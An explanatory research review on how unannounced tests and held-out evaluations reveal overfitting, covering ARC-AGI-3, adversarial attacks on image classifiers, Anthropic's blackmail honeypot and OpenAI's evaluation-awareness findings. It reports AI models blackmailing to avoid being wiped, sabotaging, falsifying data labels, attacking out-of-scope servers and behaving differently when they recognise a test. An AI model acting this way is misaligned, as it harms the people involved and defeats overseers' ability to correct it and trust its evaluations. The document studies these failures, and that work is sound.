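ARC Prize reported the May figure in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the September figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports the latest three. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

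Some of the early failure had little to do with novelty. The adapter adds 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on the same hidden games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. *DiG-bench* (2026) suggests that perception was another obstacle. It rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games, cleared every level. The text versions were approximate, and the public originals are easier than the hidden games, so this doesn't show how much of the low score came from trouble reading the grid. But a model that cannot keep track of the board will fail familiar and unfamiliar games for the same reason.

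The rest of the rise could come from better general reasoning or from training on similar games. Models did become far more capable in 2026, and the contest's organizers point to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The foundation wants its leaderboard to measure systems without special preparation, but it can't inspect the companies' training data, and any model finished after March could have been trained on similar games.

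Chollet's standard of developer-aware generalization is therefore easiest to meet by testing existing models on the day a new format comes out. Even at launch, ARC-AGI-3 was not a complete surprise, because a preview contest in mid-2025 had made three of the games public. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. If it keeps the format secret until then and tests the current models with both harnesses on the first day, it will have a much cleaner test of how they handle a task their developers did not know about.

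## Defences of image classifiers against attacks their designers did not foresee

People who attack an image classifier choose images to defeat that particular classifier, whereas the ARC organizers hid their puzzles but didn't design them to defeat a particular entry. Attackers look for an *adversarial example*, a picture that the classifier mislabels because of changes so small that a person would still label it correctly. The standard defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers make such pictures during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly.

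An attack program usually finds the changes by calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's error, moving every pixel a little in the direction that increases it, and repeating this many times. The changes must stay within a limit. The most common limit, L∞, caps the change to any single colour value, for example at 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Another, L2, caps the overall change to the picture. A real attacker can ignore both limits, but developers have mostly trained classifiers against attacks that obey one of them and then tested against the same kind of attack, which makes it a known test.

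### Snow, wood grain and other new attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) built a test from other kinds of change to an image. The paper's 2023 revision contains nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. One adds snowflakes to the picture, one overlays rings like wood grain, and one warps the image. In each attack, a program adjusts details, such as the brightness of every snowflake, until the classifier fails or the change reaches its limit. Eight of the attacks form a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, and a classifier's score is its average accuracy under them. Developers may not use these eight while building a defence, but they may tune on the other eleven.

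The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the classifiers tested. The last column is the lowest accuracy under any of the eight attacks.

| Classifier | Trained against | No attack | L∞ attack | Average of the eight | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞ | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base | L∞ | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
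| ResNet-50 | L2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Nothing | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Swin-base | Nothing | 85.3 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | Nothing | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

The benefit of adversarial training carried over only partly to the new attacks. Training against L∞ raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0 to 38.9% under the L∞ attack and from 1.6% to 10.0% under the eight others. The version trained against L2 did worse under the L∞ attack but better on average under the others, so choosing between the two by L∞ accuracy would have meant choosing the one that did worse against the other attacks. In the project's earlier experiments, training against increasingly large L∞ changes kept improving accuracy under L∞ attacks after average accuracy across the whole range of attacks had started to fall.

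The eight attacks do not seem to be harder in general than the L∞ attack, judging by the undefended classifiers. Swin-base, for example, classified no images correctly under the L∞ attack and 15.2% under the others. ConvNeXt-base, which had been trained against L∞, fell from 58.0% under the L∞ attack to 22.3% under the others. This drop is therefore good evidence that much of its protection was specific to the attack its developers had prepared for.

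DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model whose developers had not trained it against attacks, had the highest average. Its size makes this an unfair comparison of training methods. Still, ranking these classifiers by L∞ accuracy would have put it behind all four that had adversarial training.

These figures describe models from 2023 or earlier. The attacks in a suite like ImageNet-UA are unannounced only for defences built before its release, and anyone building a defence now can read the code for all nineteen. Developers who follow the rules keep the eight test attacks out of training, but they still know that the test includes snow and wood grain, just as the team in the earlier example knew its classifier would face fog.

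### Later tests with more kinds of attack

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The leading classifiers had trained on at most 12% of these 180 attacks. To adjust for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each classifier's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a small network trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier did as well as the network trained against the attack.

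The best average score was 67.76, but the best score on a classifier's worst attack was 3.30. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing gets 10% right, and every defence did worse than guessing under at least one attack. The three classifiers that scored best on their worst attack ranked only fourth to sixth by average. When the researchers trained one kind of defence for longer, its average score generally rose while its score on its worst attack fell.

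A more recent test found a smaller gap of the same kind. *RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard that tests each defence with a fixed set of strong attacks, under the limit its developers trained for. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten of the leaderboard's models under several limits instead of L∞ alone. The models' accuracy averaged 12.3 points lower across these limits than under L∞, and was 23.5 points lower in the worst case.

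There is some theory about when protection should carry over. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, consider a developer who trains against a set of changes S, while the attacker can use a larger set T. Let L(S) and L(T) be the classifier's average loss (a measure of error) when the attacker picks the most harmful change from each set. The classifier first converts a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and then chooses a label from them. Let V(T) be the largest distance between the features of two altered versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures. Then

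L(T) − L(S) ≤ ρ · σ · V(T),

where σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ how fast the loss can change with the output. In other words, if the new changes barely move the features, they can't do much extra harm.

Developers can't calculate V(T) without knowing T, so they have to assume that features that stay steady under known changes will also stay fairly steady under unknown ones. Nothing guarantees this for an attack of a very different kind. The paper's method trains classifiers to keep their features steady under known changes. It set records against several unforeseen attacks and leads the worst-attack ranking in *MultiRobustBench*, but its score there was only 3.30, which means it still failed almost completely against at least one attack.

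Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude that developers should also plan how to update a defence quickly once a new attack appears, and that researchers should measure how long recovery takes. This is sensible for a spam filter, where a day of bad filtering is tolerable, but it helps much less if a single successful attack could cause the harm the defence is meant to prevent.

### Attacks built after the defence is fixed

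The attacks described so far were all general-purpose. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends a stricter test, the *adaptive attack*. The attacker starts only after the developers have fully specified their defence, uses full knowledge of how it works, and is bound only by the limits the developers stated. The paper compares ending an evaluation with an adaptive attack to scoring a model on its test data. If the developers then change the defence, the attacker has to adapt the attack to the new version.

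An adaptive attack is harsher than a surprise language or an ARC puzzle because the attacker chooses inputs to exploit one system's weaknesses, but it can also be less novel. Athalye and colleagues used new search methods on exactly the kind of change the developers had claimed to withstand. ImageNet-UA used a standard search method on unfamiliar kinds of change, and a defence can pass either test while failing the other.

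They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. For four of these, the table compares the accuracy under attack that the developers reported with the accuracy under the adaptive attack. Datasets and limits differ between rows.

| Defence | Developers' own test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
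| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on a side effect that prevented attack programs from calculating useful directions in which to change the pixels. The usual attacks therefore failed, although pictures that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found such pictures by estimating the directions in other ways, and defeated six of the defences completely and one partially.

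Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, is a clear case of overfitting to a known test. The standard attack didn't work on such inputs, so the developers wrote their own, trained the classifier against it and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues measured the same 80% under the developers' attack but 30% under a stronger one. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy under the same limit on changes to the image, so the encoding had made the classifier less secure while raising its reported accuracy.

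The two defences that didn't depend on this side effect were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not refute their developers' claims, which were modest. The stronger defence kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, where an undefended classifier gets 95% without an attack.

### When developers attack their own defences

Researchers took up the recommendation to test new defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way by their developers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. The developers of almost all of these had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues' attacks reduced the accuracy of every defence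 substantially below what had been claimed. They told the developers of all thirteen, and those of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The researchers picked the thirteen defences before knowing the results and reported all of them, so they didn't select for failure. But the thirteen aren't a random sample, because the researchers wanted variety and took only one defence for each basic idea. If the sample were random, finding all thirteen vulnerable would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of such defences were vulnerable.

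The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Their incentives probably contributed too. Developers who find a weakness will usually fix it and try again, and they stop when their attacks fail. By then, those attacks have become development tasks, and the final score is biased upward in the same way as the best score from many variants tried on a known test. An adaptive attack is therefore much better evidence when it comes from people who had no part in building the defence.

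A successful attack refutes a claim of security, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker lacked skill or time. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences and that nobody can automate the work. Two defences are also hard to compare fairly, since one may have faced a better attacker. As a compromise, *RobustBench* tests every entry against the same fixed attacks, and its organizers add adaptive ones when an automatic check indicates that the standard result may be unreliable.

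### Scoring several attacks together

When evaluators use more than one attack, the way they combine the results can matter as much as the attacks. Suppose a classifier faces attacks A and B on the same 100 pictures, with these results:

| | Correct under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under A | 35 | 25 |
| Wrong under A | 25 | 15 |

Each attack leaves 60% accuracy, so the average is 60% and so is the result for the worse attack. But an attacker who can try both on every picture will succeed on 65 of them, and only 35% survive. Let s(x, a) be 1 if the classifier is right about picture x under attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. The two ways of taking the worst case are

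worst single attack = min over a of [mean over x of s(x, a)] = 60%,

worst attack for each picture = mean over x of [min over a of s(x, a)] = 35%.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend the per-picture score because a real attacker isn't restricted to one method. They add that in practice this score is often close to the result for the worst single attack. That makes sense when the attacks are similar and fool the classifier on the same pictures, but five independent attacks that each leave 60% accuracy would together leave 8%.

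A classifier's per-picture score, the share of pictures it classifies correctly under every attack, cannot exceed its accuracy under the worst single attack. So although ConvNeXt-base averaged 22.3% across the eight attacks in ImageNet-UA, its per-picture score is at most 2.5%, and DINOv2's is at most 14.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues reported the average, which is appropriate if a classifier will meet one of these attacks at random, but far too optimistic if an attacker can choose which one.

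### Which safety claims need which test

With enough varied unannounced tasks, evaluators can estimate how often a system fails in the kind of situation they sampled. An adaptive attack is a search for the worst failure, and finding one doesn't show how often it would happen by chance. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran their attacks without the step that adjusts the details to fool the classifier, the changes to the images reduced accuracy moderately, but accuracy collapsed when they included that step. Random snowflakes are a better guide than adjusted ones to how a classifier will perform on images from a camera in ordinary bad weather.

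The researchers chose the eight attacks in ImageNet-UA for their variety and strength rather than how often they occur, so ConvNeXt-base's accuracy of 22.3% doesn't predict its accuracy in use. Results from a pool of unannounced tasks have the same limitation if the organizers picked the tasks for being interesting.

Suppose a company claims that a language model trained to admit its mistakes in programming also does so in unfamiliar office work. Unannounced tasks are a good test of this claim because it is about how often something happens. If the model passes 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure, its true failure rate on such cases is probably below 1 in 1,000. An adaptive attack would add little, because there is almost certainly some contrived situation in which the model conceals a mistake.

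A claim that nobody can get the model to help build a weapon needs to be tested with adaptive attacks, since people will actively search for exceptions. If a model refuses 99.9% of unannounced requests, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A monitor meant to catch a model that is trying to evade it also needs adaptive attacks, as do blind tests of detection methods whose developers claim they would work against such a model.

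The hardest claims to test concern very rare disasters that can happen without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so unannounced tasks are almost useless here unless their organizers can focus on the dangerous situations. An adaptive search has a better chance of finding the failure, and if capable attackers try hard and find nothing, that is some evidence that the system won't fail by chance either. But if they do find a failure, somebody still has to judge whether it could plausibly happen without an attacker.

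## Anthropic's test of training against a known misbehaviour evaluation

The developers of thermometer encoding overfitted their image classifier to an attack they had written themselves. A company that develops language models can make a similar mistake by training a model on scenarios that closely resemble a safety test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried such training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the training nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it on a separate assessment.

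### The blackmail scenario and the wider assessment

The test consists of *honeypot evaluations*, staged situations that give a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. In the best-known one, the model handles a company's email and has been told to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is about to wipe it, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair or accept being wiped. In the other two scenarios, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic calls such behaviour *agentic misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same report.

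Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour mainly to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model answered but took no actions. They think that when the model had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

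The separate measure was Anthropic's *automated alignment assessment*, which covers a broader range of failures and includes an overall score for misaligned behaviour. The researchers did not train on it. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. The scenario therefore can't have appeared in their pretraining text, which rules out the most common form of contamination.

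### From close copies to advice

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and could achieve it unethically, for example by sabotaging a competing AI to avoid being shut down. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not taken the unethical option and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

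Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little, even though every transcript showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation. The average rate across the three honeypots fell from 22% to 15%. In many of the transcripts, the model had simply ignored the chance to misbehave.

To get better responses, the researchers added instructions to the prompts, for example telling the model to think carefully and to respect rules and human decisions. They removed these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. The new transcripts more often contained explicit reasoning about ethics, and training on them reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 3%. A larger set reduced it to about 1%.

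The researchers also tried training data that looked much less like the test. In their "difficult advice" set, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, someone responsible for protecting a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to do more without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but leaves the decision to the people in charge.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
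|---|---|---|
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Close copies, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Close copies, model gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Larger set with ethical reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice set matched the best result from training on the close copies, with a twenty-eighth of the data. It also produced the model with the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the wider assessment. The models trained on close copies had learned to pass the honeypots, but Anthropic found no improvement on that assessment.

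### How training uses up a warning sign

Kutasov and colleagues consider training on close copies risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. The blackmail test was useful because it revealed that safety training based on chats did not cover agents. That problem is much broader than the exact story of Kyle and his affair, which few people are worried about.

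Some invented numbers show how much information such training can destroy. Suppose half of all models have a general tendency to misbehave as agents, and the blackmail test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A model that passes has only a 17% chance of having the tendency. Then suppose every developer trains on close copies of the test, after which only 5% of the models with the tendency fail, along with 1% of the others. A model that passes now has a 49% chance of having the tendency, so the test provides almost no information even though the scores look much better.

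This objection doesn't apply to every safety test. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules). If developers only want to block that jailbreak, the test covers the whole problem, so they only need a better score. The objection applies when they treat the score as evidence about situations outside the test.

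Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the close copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, none of which had been trained on the close copies. Judged only by their blackmail scores, these models would have seemed about equally safe.

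This comparison is weaker evidence about training methods than the experiments are, because Anthropic changed many things between the models. For instance, it improved its other training data and its rewards, and Opus 4.5 is a different class of model from Sonnet 4.5. The close copies may not have caused Sonnet 4.5's worse behaviour elsewhere, but they did make its blackmail score a poor guide to that behaviour.

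In the shorter report, Anthropic writes that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Haiku 4.5 was trained on close copies of that evaluation, so its perfect score means little. The later models' scores are better evidence because Anthropic had stopped using the copies, although it still chose its new methods partly by how well they reduced blackmail.

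### Whether distance from the test made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues argue that training is more likely to generalize if its data differ from the test. Their comparison does not isolate that effect, because the advice set also had better answers. Claude drafted a response to each request for advice, and a new instance of Claude then rewrote it to agree more closely with the relevant part of Anthropic's *constitution*, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the close copies.

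The rewriting made a big difference. Without it, training on the advice set only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from Claude Sonnet 4's initial 22% to 19%, while the close copies had reduced it to about 3% with added instructions alone. So without rewriting, the close copies seem to have worked much better on the honeypots, although they also contained about ten times as much text. The advice set's advantage on the wider assessment could come from the rewriting, from how different the set was from the test, or from both.

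The researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting the answers in the close copies in the same way, matching the amount of text, and running the wider assessment again. If training on the close copies still didn't improve the result, their similarity to the test would be the likely cause. If it did, the quality of the answers would mostly explain the earlier failure.

Other experiments provide better evidence that training on very different material can help. In one series, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none written to resemble the honeypots. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was higher than 22% because these experiments began with a base model and measured only blackmail. The rate also kept falling as the researchers added more documents, up to 350 million tokens. Luck in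 choosing the best of several variants would not normally produce such a steady trend.

In another experiment, Anthropic added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary training chats. The users' requests stayed the same, the tools were of no use for them, and the model never had to act as an agent. Even so, its behaviour on the honeypots improved slightly faster during training. This fits the idea that the original safety training had been too uniform, and that part of the problem was that it rarely included tools.

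### What the developers knew

The wider assessment was held out from training, but it was not an unannounced task. The researchers knew what it measured and could run it on each new version of a model, so they could use its results to choose methods.

*Teaching Claude Why* calls the honeypots "held out" as well. This is correct for the models trained on advice or documents, because they did not train on the honeypots or close copies of them. But the researchers were trying to reduce the honeypot scores, so for them the honeypots were development tasks throughout. They describe testing many variants of their datasets as one of the most important parts of the work, and they recommend looking for solutions that generalize to a held-out evaluation.

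Selecting the best of many variants can't explain a fall from 22% to 1%. If the researchers used the wider assessment to make that selection, it could explain a small lead on that assessment, such as one between two similar training sets. The main finding is that the close copies failed to improve results on the wider assessment. Nobody would select them for that failure, so it is more convincing than the exact size of the advice set's lead.

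In another project, Anthropic hid the test from Claude, which was developing the methods. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude looked for ways to correct ten alignment failures in a smaller model. It found fixes for all ten that improved the model's scores on the benchmarks Claude was working on without making the model less capable. The best methods also worked on alignment benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

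This is good evidence that a method developed on known safety tests can work on others. It doesn't show that the methods worked as well on the additional tests as on the known ones. One of the additional tests also used Petri, a public tool that simulates long conversations to provoke misbehaviour, and Claude may have learned about Petri from its training data. When the developer is a language model, an organizer who wants a test to be unannounced has to consider the model's training data as well as what the model has been shown.

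Researchers can also look for failures that earlier tests missed. In a follow-up to the original blackmail study, Anthropic reports four more kinds of failure, where agents in simulated workplaces altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person standing in for a human overseer. Anthropic explored many situations where a failure would be harmful, so the findings don't show how common such failures are, but they do show why a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation is not enough to establish that a model is safe.

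### Models that recognize a test

A low rate of misbehaviour may also reflect *evaluation awareness*, meaning that the model recognized its situation as a test, which may have changed how it behaved. Hiding a test from developers does not prevent this, because a scenario that nobody at the company has seen can still look staged to the model, for example if an incriminating email turns up at exactly the right moment.

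Evaluation awareness could also explain the results of training on close copies. After seeing thousands of scenarios in which an AI finds a convenient way to misbehave, a model might have learned to recognize that pattern and behave well whenever it appears. It would then pass the honeypots but do no better in less obvious situations, as the experiments found. The advice set contains no scenarios in which the AI itself has a convenient way to misbehave, so a model trained on it has less opportunity to learn the pattern.

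Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on the close copies, was unusually good at recognizing tests. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that the model's system card, the technical report released with it, described it as far more aware of its situation than earlier models. The close copies may not be the cause, because more capable models may recognize tests more often anyway. Anthropic could test this by training two copies of the same model, one on the close copies and the other on the advice set, and measuring how often each recognizes new honeypots.

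Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by having another language model read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two related measures. *Verbalized metagaming* is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. *Oversight gaming* is the narrower case in which the model appears to act on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test's result. OpenAI suggests treating tests with verbalized metagaming much like contaminated ones.

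Both measures depend on what the model writes. A model might recognize a test without mentioning it, and GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. The reported rates of awareness are therefore probably too low. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic has used Natural Language Autoencoders, which turn a model's internal representations into readable text, in audits of models before their release. If the text is accurate, it could reveal awareness that the model doesn't mention.

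### How much awareness could explain

The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives rates of awareness from two sources. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, ran the model through six environments built to reveal strategic deception or sabotage. OpenAI measured awareness in a simulation built from real coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models.

| Model | Setting | Runs with stated awareness |
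|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Several models | Original coding work | 0.76% |

Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing. Awareness would have to explain a large difference between models in one simulated research task, where GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

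Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognizes the test, and suppose it never misbehaves in those runs. If it misbehaves in a share m of all runs, its rate in the remaining runs is

m / (1 − a).

With m = 0.17% and a = 50.6%, this gives 0.34%, still about a hundredth of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. For GPT-6 Astra to misbehave as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in runs where it didn't recognize the test, it would have had to recognize the test in 99.5% of runs. Stated awareness at the reported level therefore can't explain the difference.

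The reported rates are averages over all six environments, and the research task may have been easier to recognize than the others. Apollo's caution is reasonable, but the result is still some evidence of improvement, unless GPT-6 Astra almost always knew it was being tested and rarely said so.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, raises a similar objection to another test. On very difficult hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a honeypot, a server outside its task, in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The post argues that awareness of being tested could explain GPT-6 Astra's good result, but it also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in metagaming in nearly all of its runs. OpenAI reports that some of this reasoning was about how the honeypot had been built, and GPT-5.6 Sol still attacked it more than half the time. Recognizing a test doesn't always make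 a model behave well, so evaluators need to know how a model acts when it recognizes a test, as well as how often it recognizes one.

Recognising a test can even increase misbehaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking problems and found that it sometimes attacked open-source software projects outside its task. The model often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it believes nobody can get hurt, the test overstates the danger. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail results suggests a bias in the same direction, since a model that thinks it is in a dramatic story may play the villain.

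The most recent system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, because greater awareness makes the scores less informative without showing that the model behaves worse. However, an unchanged score doesn't show that behaviour outside tests is unchanged.

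### What realism achieves

Making tests look more like ordinary use seems to reduce how often models state awareness of being tested. GPT-6 Astra did so in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 41.1% or more in Apollo's tests. The tasks and measurement methods differ, so realism may not explain the whole difference. On the same simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra stated awareness more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a simulation that is realistic enough for one model may not be realistic enough for its successor.

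To check whether the simulation looked real, OpenAI showed a language model pairs of transcripts, one original and one simulated with GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to pick the original. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also repeated its comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without the tasks in which either model said it was being tested. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks and about 57% fewer in this smaller set, so the improvement doesn't depend on the excluded tasks. This second check can't rule out that a model recognized a test without saying so, but it is simple, and Anthropic could apply it to the honeypots.

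Realistic tests have their own disadvantage, because ordinary work seldom gives a model a reason to do something terrible. GPT-6 Astra received only 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks. Honeypots produce many more failures when a model is inclined to misbehave, but they look staged because they combine a motive, an opportunity and a lack of obvious alternatives. To test whether a model would blackmail someone, an evaluator has to write a scenario in which blackmail is tempting. Keeping the scenario secret prevents the developers from training on it, but the model may still notice that it is contrived.

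## OpenAI's tests of alignment training on independently built evaluations

Anthropic's researchers chose the tests they used to track progress while developing their training methods. In early 2026, OpenAI took another group's published method and evaluated it on different tests. The method had worked well on its developers' own questions, but most of the benefit didn't carry over. A few months later, OpenAI reported much broader gains from a method of its own, though its researchers already knew many of the tests.

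### Training on stories about AIs

Language models learn from a lot of text about AI, much of which describes AIs that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes models misbehave and whether text about well-behaved AIs makes them behave better. They trained small models (6.9 billion weights) from scratch. For some, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a temptation and makes either a good or a bad choice.

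Their test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts, and generated thousands of documents about situations similar to each one. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no documents for them.

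| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| With documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the aligned documents remained after ordinary chat training. But the textbook questions are a known held-out set, because the same language model wrote all the questions in the same two-choice format. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak to test as agents, and that they did not test the reasoning training that leading companies now use.

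### OpenAI's re-test

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of the documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers added them in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining on general text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number about misaligned AIs. A third copy skipped midtraining.

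OpenAI then trained all three models to reason through mathematics, coding and similar problems. It left out safety training because that could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

Tice and colleagues had already published their data, so they couldn't adjust it in response to OpenAI's tests. Some of these tests were public, including a version of the blackmail scenario, but others were internal to OpenAI and so were close to unannounced tasks for the method's developers.

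| Tests, from most to least similar to the documents | Result |
|---|---|
| Article questions | Aligned documents best, no documents second, misaligned documents worst |
| Textbook questions | Smaller differences |
| Seven chat evaluations | Both kinds of document as good as or better than none, with little difference between them on five |
| Agent tasks | No significant difference on average |

The model trained on aligned documents did better in the blackmail scenario, one of the two remaining chat evaluations, but the model trained on misaligned documents did better on the other, a benchmark of concern for human well-being. The agent tasks included tests for secret rule-breaking, as well as coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. On the agent tasks, training on aligned documents produced the best score on two tests and the worst on another.

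The model trained on misaligned documents was an essential comparison because stories about bad AIs improved the chat results about as much as stories about good ones. Without it, those results would have looked like evidence that models imitate the good AIs they read about. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment more salient to the model. The third model got no extra text, so any extra text might have helped. Training a fourth model on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would have tested this.

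### What else changed besides the tests

OpenAI also changed the model and much of the training, so the re-test does not isolate how well a method works on unfamiliar tests.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | 500 million tokens in midtraining, plus 5 billion in pretraining for the main models | 340 million tokens in midtraining |
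| Other text in midtraining | About 50 billion tokens | None |
| Later training | Chat training with safety examples | Reasoning training without safety examples |

The documents may also have differed, because OpenAI seems to have worked from an earlier version of the study. OpenAI quotes about 75% good choices for the original aligned model, whereas the February 2026 version of *Alignment Pretraining* reports 91% when the prompt asks for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

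Any of these changes could have weakened the method, but they don't explain the whole pattern. OpenAI also tested its three models on the original questions, where they ranked in the expected order, so the documents had affected them. But they did not rank in that order on most of the other tests.

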